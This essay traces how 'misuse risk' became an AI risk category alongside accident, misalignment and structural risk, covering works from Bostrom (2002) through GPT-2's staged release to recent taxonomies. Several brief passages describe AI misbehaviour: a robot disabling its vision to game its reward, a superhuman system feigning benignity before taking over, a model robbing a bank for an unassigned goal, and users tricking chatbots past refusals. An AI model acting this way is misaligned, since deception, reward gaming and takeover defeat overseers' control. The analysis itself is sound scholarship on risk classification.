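# The history and limits of "misuse risk" as an AI risk category

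## What "misuse" meant before 2018

Misuse risk is the risk that a person will use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm. Researchers and governments now commonly list it beside accident risk, misalignment and structural risk, a grouping that took shape between about 2016 and 2024. Definitions still differ on whether the person must intend the harm. The narrower term "malicious use" covers only intended harm.

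*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that gathers risks from earlier classifications, gives a plain example of misuse in which someone has a language model write fake news for political gain. The model works as its makers designed it, and the user intends the harm.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot trained on factory floors. The robot may use the same harsh cleaning materials in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one before.

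Misalignment means that a system pursues aims, or knowingly takes actions, that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose the designers reward the same robot for an office free of messes. It may disable its own vision so that it never finds any, which earns the reward but isn't what the designers wanted.

Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment that AI creates or that its developers work in, and no single actor is at fault. If several institutions race to deploy powerful systems, each has a reason to skimp on precautions, because the careful ones fall behind. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, raised this worry in 2016, before "structural risk" became the standard label.

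The boundaries between the four categories have changed over time. Amodei and colleagues counted both robot examples as accidents, and in texts of that period "accident" usually includes what later writers call misalignment.

### Two older meanings

Other fields had their own meanings for "misuse" long before it became a category of AI risk. In automation research, *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which involves no ill will and can bias operators' decisions or lead them to monitor a machine badly. The paper defined disuse as the neglect of a machine that could have helped, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. It used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the performance of the people left to run it. Abuse can promote misuse, because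 it leaves the operator with whatever jobs the machine does not do.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an example of misuse in this tradition's sense. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See cited the case in *Trust in automation* as an example of people trusting a machine when they should not, and their definition of misuse includes the word "inadvertently". In the vocabulary of AI risk, the grounding would count as an accident, perhaps with some negligence by the crew.

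In the life sciences, "misuse" implies a hostile purpose. The main reference is the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), which a committee wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The committee described a "dual use" dilemma in which the techniques that improve medicine and farming can also be "misused for bioterrorism". It noted that arms-control specialists already used "dual use" to mean technology intended for civilians that can also serve military purposes. That older meaning concerns who the user is, and military use may be lawful. AI policy later adopted the biosecurity meaning, which concerns whether the ends are beneficial or harmful.

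The committee gave a good deal of attention to how hard it is for outsiders to judge the purpose of research. Many methods for developing weakened live vaccines against viruses can also have offensive applications. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but permits research for peaceful or protective purposes, so two laboratories could do the same experiment and only one would break the treaty. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention, then ran the largest biological weapons complex ever created, part of it under civilian cover. By the early 1990s the complex involved more than 60,000 people. The committee concluded that nobody can tell in advance, in categorical terms or by remote observation which research is legitimate and which should be banned. It also thought that trying to lock up pathogens and techniques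 the way states lock up fissile material would be futile. That left a trade-off between reducing the risk of misuse and letting important research go forward.

AI safety came to use "misuse" in the same sense as the life sciences. When writers on AI risk use the word without further explanation, they have in mind a terrorist or a dictator, and seldom a ship's officer who trusts the navigation system too much. It is harder to establish whether they borrowed this hostile sense from biosecurity, because writers on existential risk were already using it two years before the committee's report. The innocent sense survived in the product-safety phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which later entered AI law and covers predictable use outside the intended purpose, whether or not anyone means harm.

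### The idea before the category

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) catalogued the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, ranked the sudden extinctions roughly by probability and put "deliberate misuse of nanotechnology" first. In this scenario, someone maliciously releases microscopic self-replicating robots that eat or poison the biosphere. Fourth on the list is "badly programmed superintelligence", in which the makers of a vastly intelligent machine mistakenly give it the wrong goals. For example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem kills the person who asked by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

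These two entries do not quite match the modern contrast between misuse and misalignment, because Bostrom applied "misuse" to nanotechnology rather than AI and did not treat it as the opposite of accident. The sixth entry on his list is "*accidental* misuse of nanotechnology", in which replicators get loose without anyone wanting them to. For Bostrom, then, misuse was the broad term, and the adjective showed whether the harm was intended. He rated the accidental kind a smaller concern than the malicious kind, since engineers could, for example, make the replicators depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

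He then conceded that the two kinds overlap. States that keep large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert do so deliberately, but they risk an accidental war. A state may even want its control systems to be somewhat risky, because a threat that leaves something to chance can be useful against a rival. If such a system led to war, the war would be partly an accident and partly the result of a deliberate act.

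The paper also describes a scenario that a present-day taxonomy would probably list as misuse, though Bostrom put it under repressive totalitarian regimes. In this scenario, a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals, and thereby forms a stable world government that realises only a small part of what the future could have held.

Thirteen years later Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, made intent one of the main dividing lines. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked how an AI system comes to be dangerous, and sorted the answers by timing and by cause. The cause may be external (somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, or the surroundings), or it may lie in the system's own self-modification. That gives eight pathways, here with an example of each from the paper:

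| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A programmer sabotages the software | Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | The system arrives complete from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system comes to pursue its own goals |
| **After deployment** | Someone orders the system to do illegal or dangerous things | A user issues a badly thought-through command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A superhuman system pretends to be benign for years, then takes over |

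Most safety work dealt with systems that are dangerous because of poor design, but Yampolskiy argued that the most important problem was intentional malevolent design. He reasoned that someone who builds a dangerous system on purpose can include every other kind of unsafe component in it, which makes such a system the hardest to defend against.

Yampolskiy's "on purpose" category is close to the later category of misuse, but broader in some ways and narrower in others. It covers people who attack a system as well as people who use one to attack others, so a hacker who flips a sign in a cancer-curing system's objective, making it maximise the number of cancers, belongs in the same cell as a user who gives criminal orders. It also covers well-meaning people, such as activists who help a confined AI escape from its laboratory because they sincerely believe that all intelligent beings should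 be free. They act deliberately but don't intend the harm that follows. The user with the badly thought-through command also means to give it, yet Yampolskiy counted that as a mistake. So the matrix sometimes sorts by whether the act was deliberate and sometimes by whether the harm was. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most of the problems fit more than one category. *The AI risk repository* later used the matrix as the starting point for its own classification by cause, and placed the fake-news example in the cell for deliberate acts after deployment.

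### Misuse beside accident

The earliest text found that pairs misuse and accident as kinds of AI risk is GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which is a few months older than Yampolskiy's paper. It is a short survey for possible funders from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. The summary refers to "risks from intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". Its example of misuse is a government or group weaponising the technology or using it for social control, and its example of an accident is someone creating an extremely powerful agent whose values are at odds with humanity's interests.

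The phrase "intentional misuse" is weak evidence that in 2015 "misuse" did not yet imply intent by itself. The survey also treats intentional misuse and loss of control as separate subjects, with one section on losing control of advanced agents and another on peace, security and privacy. One of the open questions at the end is how large the risk from intentional misuse is compared with the risk from losing control of a misaligned agent. GiveWell's staff observed that the organisations most active in the field, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had not made weaponisation and social control a major focus, though these risks seemed potentially as important.

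The survey is dated August 2015, and its contents fit that date. It describes Elon Musk's $10 million gift of 2015 for AI safety research as recent news, and it lists no source dated later than 2015. The copy that the funder now hosts, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has the same text without the date. It is much less certain that the survey was the first to pair the two words. A talk, grant proposal or mailing-list post from earlier years could easily contain the same pair, and Bostrom's definition of a sudden extinction already covered "an accident or a deliberate act of destruction". August 2015 is best taken as the latest date by which the pairing existed.

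Explicit definitions came in May 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote an essay explaining why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI could speed up the development of other very powerful technologies, which "in the wrong hands" would serve authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seeking people and institutions. "We refer to this class of risk as 'misuse risks,'" he wrote. This definition is narrower than the modern one because it places much of the danger in what AI helps people to invent.

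Karnofsky's second class was "accident risks". He argued that as goal-directed systems become more capable, they will pursue their assigned goals in more effective and less expected ways. Harm could result if the goal programmers formally specify differs from the one they have in mind, if a system fails to notice that its circumstances have changed, or if there are other technical faults. He mentioned the worry about racing here, as something that would make accidents more likely. He put the effects of widespread use, such as automation that worsens inequality, under "other risks". These were a lower priority for the organisation because he expected them to develop gradually, to be less extreme, and to be somewhat less neglected by others.

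A funder had a practical reason to divide the subject this way, because accident risks seemed to need technical research in machine learning while misuse risks seemed to need policy expertise. Karnofsky suggested that people with that expertise could begin with nearer questions, such as the misuse of surveillance and drones. The categories corresponded to different kinds of grants and experts, which may have helped them last.

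*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the following month and makes the same division, but it deals almost entirely with accidents. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly. They traced accidents to three sources: a wrong objective, an objective that takes too many resources to check often, and trouble in the learning process. They included harm that arises when developers "are not careful about the learning process", so a developer's carelessness counts as an accident here. Misuse gets one line near the end, in a list of related problems, where the entry "Abuse" is about how to prevent "the misuse of ML [machine learning] systems to attack or harm people". A separate entry, "Security", covers what a malicious adversary can do to such a system. Yampolskiy's matrix does not distinguish between attacking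 a system and using one to attack people.

The choice of "Abuse" shows that the terms were still unsettled. Parasuraman and Riley had used the word for a failing of careless designers, which is closer to what Amodei and colleagues called an accident. Amodei and colleagues also noted that public discussion often refers to work on accident risk as "AI safety". In that usage, misuse was a related problem outside AI safety.

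The two texts of 2016 are similar because the people behind them were connected. In a short notice with the same title as the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) described the paper's five problems as "related to accident risk" and mentioned that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had already advised on the 2015 survey. The early documents that use the pairing therefore come largely from one small circle, so they are weaker evidence of general use than independent documents would be.

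The vocabulary was not fixed even inside that circle. Dewey (2017), *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, is a talk on Open Philanthropy's work by the program officer in charge of it. It divided the field into misalignment risks and "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors will react to the rise of advanced AI. Neither misuse nor accident was a main heading. A report on malicious use covered the hostile cases separately and in full in 2018.

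## From the Malicious Use report to misuse, accident and structure, 2018–2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Experts on cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons, counterterrorism and AI safety discussed threats and possible defences on the first day. A smaller group voted on the second day on which defences seemed useful and tractable. After further research, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the report in February 2018.

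The Malicious Use report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which had partly funded the report. Some authors, including Amodei, Steinhardt and Open Philanthropy's Helen Toner, came from the circle behind the texts of 2015 and 2016. Yampolskiy was also an author. But others worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, or the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, so the subject had begun to reach people outside that circle.

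### Intent and scope

Brundage and colleagues defined "malicious use" loosely, in a side note, to include all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They added elsewhere that they judged harm from the victim's point of view, so a government that tracks dissidents counts as malicious even if its officials believe they are protecting public order. But police who use the same tools to catch a terrorist also intend to compromise someone's security. Brundage and colleagues recognized this and called for a public debate about which uses are appropriate. Their definition requires intent but gives no rule for distinguishing malicious aims from legitimate ones.

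The *Malicious Use* report covered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. It was also limited to cases in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. Hacking a self-driving car to make it crash was therefore in scope, although *Concrete Problems* had listed attacks on AI systems separately from abuse.

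The Malicious Use report left out indirect threats, such as unrest that might follow mass unemployment. It also left out what it called system-level threats, which arise when actors who mean no harm respond to one another. Examples included a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups and a conflict that spirals out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. The report described these threats as "real, important, and urgent" but beyond its scope.

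Brundage and colleagues also excluded AI safety, which they called an adjacent field concerned with making AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. They wrote that it studied unintended harms, while they were studying intentional ones. One of their scenarios involves a cleaning robot, like the accidents in *Concrete Problems*, but this robot has no fault, so making it more reliable would not prevent the attack. Someone buys a robot of the make that a government ministry uses, hides a bomb inside, and sends it into the ministry's car park, where it follows the ministry's own robots indoors. It sweeps corridors and collects litter until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. The police trace the robot to a shop where the buyer paid cash, and have no further leads.

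In the passage on scope, Brundage and colleagues applied "misuse" to more than hostile acts, remarking that earlier work had paid more attention to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias". Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's results, as when hiring software marks down women, and it is usually unintended. In this passage misuse is the broad term, as it was for Bostrom, and malicious use is the deliberate kind.

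The usage was not consistent, however. In the report's recommendations, "misuse" clearly means hostile use. Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed the intersection of "AI and malicious intent writ large", but the University of Cambridge's press announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, made the same claim about "AI and misuse writ large". "Unintended" was ambiguous too. The report's heading on terrorists who turn commercial drones into bombs describes these as "harmful and unintended" uses. The terrorists intend them, so "unintended" must mean unintended by the manufacturer.

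### How AI would change attacks

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change threats in three ways, and derived each from general properties of the technology. First, they expected existing threats to expand, because a trained system can do a task cheaply and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies. Their main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a particular victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, more people can attempt it, possibly including some who don't speak the victim's language. Each can also attempt it more often, and target people who were previously not worth the trouble.

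The Malicious Use report also warned of new threats. No team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. For example, an attacker can alter an image of a stop sign so slightly that a human still reads it correctly but a self-driving car does not.

Finally, the Malicious Use report predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Attackers had long had to choose between many crude attacks and a few tailored ones, and AI would ease that trade-off. It would also put distance between attackers and victims, which might make some people more willing to attack.

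The report applies these predictions to three domains. Digital security covers hacking and automated fraud. Physical security covers drones, other weapons, and attacks on machines such as cars. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The authors thought these political threats were most worrying in authoritarian states, but they also feared for public debate in democracies.

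Their four recommendations were fairly general:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the relevant people when they can foresee harmful applications.
- The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, where organisations have teams attack their own systems to find the weak points.
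- A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

In their suggestions for further research, Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, and whether a provider could let customers use a system without giving them its technical details. They also warned that companies might cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their commercial interests.

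### Misuse as a reason to withhold a model

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, faced these questions in practice when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for not releasing the full model. OpenAI feared it could be used to produce misleading news articles, impersonate people, post fake or abusive content on social media, and generate spam. Brundage, Amodei and Jack Clark, who had all worked on the 2018 report, co-wrote the announcement.

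OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the training data and the training code. It compared the decision to debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

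Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where one of the 2018 report's authors worked, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up.

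The plan to release the model in steps came later. MIT Technology Review described it as a revision that OpenAI made in May, when OpenAI began to speak of "staged release". OpenAI would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It released versions with 124 million parameters, or weights, in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In its May update, OpenAI wrote that the "misuse risk" of the second version was higher than that of the first but substantially lower than that of the largest. The term now referred to a risk that a developer could estimate for a particular model and weigh when deciding whether to release it.

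To inform those decisions, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that people there discussed misusing GPT-2 but that OpenAI found no direct misuse. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The paper sorts malicious actors by skill, from curious amateurs, through programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-resourced groups such as those that states sponsor. These groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model but were the hardest to monitor, so the monitoring provided weaker evidence about them than about amateurs.

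Researchers also tested how GPT-2 could be misused. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of it on extremist texts and showed that these versions could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found fake news written by the models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, and OpenAI said that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It released the model in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights could at best have delayed access to such a model.

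OpenAI learned more from GPT-3 because it ran the model on its own servers and gave outside developers access to it there. Brundage and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement in 2018. OpenAI no longer had to rely on forums to find out what people were doing with its model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors. Their purposes were much more varied than the political disinformation the company had prepared for, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of generated text because it expected long fake articles, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on how often people broke its policies.

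These cases also stretched the definition. OpenAI counted acting out a racist fantasy with a chatbot as misuse, even though the person doing so may have no victim in mind and it is hard to say whose security they intend to compromise.

People who were involved still disagree about whether the caution of 2019 was justified. In 2025 the company's post *How we think about safety and alignment* described it as an instance of "outsized caution". Brundage, who had since left, replied that the gradual release had been entirely consistent with the company's later practice. Nolan also quoted his complaint that the post put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The lack of observed misuse does not settle the disagreement, because the model may never have been very dangerous or its misuse may have gone undetected.

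### Looking past the last step

Three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Dafoe directed Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and had co-written the 2018 report. Their essay discussed the system-level threats that the report had set aside.

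They began with the existing categories. Misuse risks involve the possibility that "people use AI in an unethical manner", most clearly when their motives are malicious. They used "accident" in its usual sense and gave the example of a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. They wrote that dividing AI risks into these two categories had become "a prevailing approach in the field", found in introductions to AI and in comments by scholars and journalists. As recently as 2017, Dewey's talk had divided the field differently.

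"Unethical" covers more than "malicious". Suppose an employer secretly uses software to guess which of its staff are pregnant, so that it can plan for their absence. The employer wishes nobody harm and can hardly be said to aim at undermining anyone's security, but many people would call the practice unethical. It would be misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, but probably not malicious use under the 2018 report's. The broader term is harder to apply, because people disagree more about what is unethical than about what somebody was trying to do. The 2018 report had called algorithmic bias unintentional misuse, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned "accidental algorithmic bias" in passing, which placed it under accidents instead.

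They objected that the two-way split covers only the last step in the causal chain leading to a harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system going wrong. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. But the chain is often much longer, and there may be better places to intervene earlier in it.

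They distinguished the perspectives by asking whose behaviour would have to change for the risk to fall. From the misuse perspective it is the malicious individual, whose motives, incentives or access could be altered, and from the accident perspective it is an engineer, who could be more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, a change in one agent could make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective is for situations where the risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

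Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause it. Their timetables interlocked, so a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and governments acting largely out of defensive motives and uncertainty had little room to wait. The trains worked as intended, and nobody needed to misuse them. Replacing a single general or railway planner would not have helped much, because the successor would have had the same timetables and the same fear of mobilising too late. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Whether or not the railways contributed to war in 1914, the example shows how a technology could raise the risk of war without misuse or malfunction.

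AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state that feared losing its weapons might escalate first in a crisis. AI would then raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

### The Uber crash

Structure can also affect how people build AI, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated with a recent death. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed brittle computer vision. But in May, Fortune (2018) reported investigators' preliminary findings that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that its automatic emergency braking was disabled.

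According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures. Reducing the risk therefore also meant changing the incentives, for example through regulation and legal liability.

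The official findings, published nine months after the essay, complicate this account. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and if she had been paying attention she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The software had also never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so the commentators who blamed the car's vision were partly right. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, this death looks less structural than they suggested, because a change in one person's behaviour would probably have made a large difference.

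Their argument applies better to Uber's testing programme than to the night of the collision. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency" and faulted Uber for failing to guard against it. Another operator might well have become distracted in the same way. Parasuraman and Riley would have called this misuse, in their sense of overreliance. The board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). His description is very close to the essay's, but the board's list of contributing factors covers Uber's safety culture, Herzberg's own crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and does not mention competition.

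Structural pressures are harder to relieve between states, which have no common authority to regulate them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited Bob Work, a policymaker who knew that autonomous weapons carry serious accident risks. He expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. For such problems, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended shared norms and institutions, and they wanted to bring in historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. People working on misuse had looked for lessons in biotechnology, and those working on accidents had looked in machine learning. The structural perspective therefore called for a different kind of expert, as each of Karnofsky's two classes of risk had.

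Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted a structural perspective to "complement" the misuse and accident perspectives, not to add a third category of risk. They expected it to reveal causes behind risks that at first look like accidents or misuse. The Uber crash, for example, can be both an accident and a product of incentives. The phrase "structural risks" appears only once in the essay, in the last paragraph, but later writers turned the perspective into a category. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes the division of catastrophic AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks as the highest-level typology that researchers had proposed.

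## Disputes over negligence, accident and misalignment, 2020–2025

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), written by a large group of researchers mostly at Stanford, defined misuse partly by how the model behaves. It applied the word to cases where the model works as technically intended, for example by generating text or video, but the user's goal is to cause harm. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

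The 2021 definition of misuse, which required the model to be working as intended, was narrower than malicious use in the 2018 report. Someone who hacks a self-driving car to make it crash stops the model from working as intended, so the attack is malicious use but not misuse under the 2021 definition. That definition shows why better engineering alone won't prevent misuse, since there may be no fault to repair. But it became harder to apply once companies trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, the model is working as intended in producing fluent text but not in failing to refuse.

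### From accident to misalignment

The term paired with misuse was also changing, from accidents in Amodei and colleagues (2016) to misalignment in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and separately whether it tends to use them harmfully of its own accord. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

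A model's hacking skill is dangerous whether a criminal or the model itself directs it. It is also odd to call it an accident when a model competently robs a bank to pursue a goal nobody gave it.

The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divided AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It listed accidents instead among "risk amplifiers", which make all the other risks worse. Another amplifier was corporate indifference, where a company accepts a known risk for profit. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) kept the older usage, describing accident risks as including misalignment.

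### Whether a foreseen harm can be an accident

In January 2023, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger criticized the division of AI risks into accident and misuse in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger (2023) argued that neither word fits the disasters he was most worried about. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, and thought that most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. Such a catastrophe would not be misuse, because the people responsible would not want it. He also objected to calling it an accident, writing in the discussion that followed that "a known side-effect is not an accident." In his view, the people responsible should have known better, and some almost certainly would have known, so the word would absolve them.

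In this middle ground, the law roughly treats people as reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it anyway, and as negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In everyday speech, "negligence" covers both. The Uber engineers who disabled the emergency braking presumably meant no harm, but they can hardly have thought that doing so made the car safer.

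Several people replied that accidents can be somebody's fault. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associated "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. People call the crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural", not "accident", sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful.

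Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the 2023 evaluation paper, thought the two views were compatible. If "accident" implies that nobody was negligent, then unintended harm caused by negligence falls between accident and misuse.

Others defended the distinction because newcomers need it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, distinguished an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because those people wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the deliberate kind, however often he says otherwise. A forum post called *Proposal* recommended answering "accident risk" when someone asks whether you are talking about misuse.

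One commenter suggested "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them. He also preferred to focus on the AI's properties rather than its developers' state of mind.

Much of this disagreement was about connotations, as Byrnes suspected. But Krueger also raised a substantive question when he asked what "intend" means. It could mean that people sought an outcome, or only that they knew their behaviour would probably lead to it. Negligence is hard to classify until that is settled.

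Krueger's post recommended a primer on structural risk, but one of the people who wrote the primer has since come to doubt that sorting risks this way helps much. When something goes wrong, the cause is often a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. One could call a case misuse if it is mostly due to malice and an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

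### Three ways of redrawing the lines

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, built a classification around accountability. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, started from the condition that AI has caused harm to a whole society, and then asked up to five questions about the people who created it:

1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
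2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

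Every set of answers leads to a type, so the scheme is exhaustive. Critch and Russell pointed out that exhaustiveness alone proves little, because sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive.

Krueger's known side effects belong under willful indifference. In the story illustrating this category, a company's automated testing system learns to win users by causing them to create problems for each other that only the company's products solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. Outside auditors find no fault because nobody can interpret the system, and the company continues as before.

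However, Type 4 covers only part of negligence, because it requires that the creators expected a substantial risk. A company that never looked for risks would fall under Type 3, together with a company that tested thoroughly and was unlucky, so the classification could reward companies for not looking.

It is also unclear who counts as a creator. To illustrate criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell imagined someone repurposing delivery-drone software for drones that carry explosives, although its developers meant no harm. They were also unsure how to classify Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for hate speech, and suggested it might be Type 3 or perhaps Type 5.

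*The AI risk repository* classifies risks with three separate labels instead of a tree. "Entity" records whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action causes the risk. "Timing" records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. "Intent" records whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Each label has an "other" option for risks that are mixed or unclear.

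The compilers collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could code 1,480 of them this way. The 2026 version gives these shares:

| Label | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

These numbers describe what taxonomies list, not how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is. The compilers have not tested whether independent coders would choose the same labels. Still, about three in ten entries don't make clear whether anyone intends the harm. The coding also implies an answer to Krueger's question. If "intentional" means that the outcome was expected, then a known side effect is intentional even if nobody wanted it.

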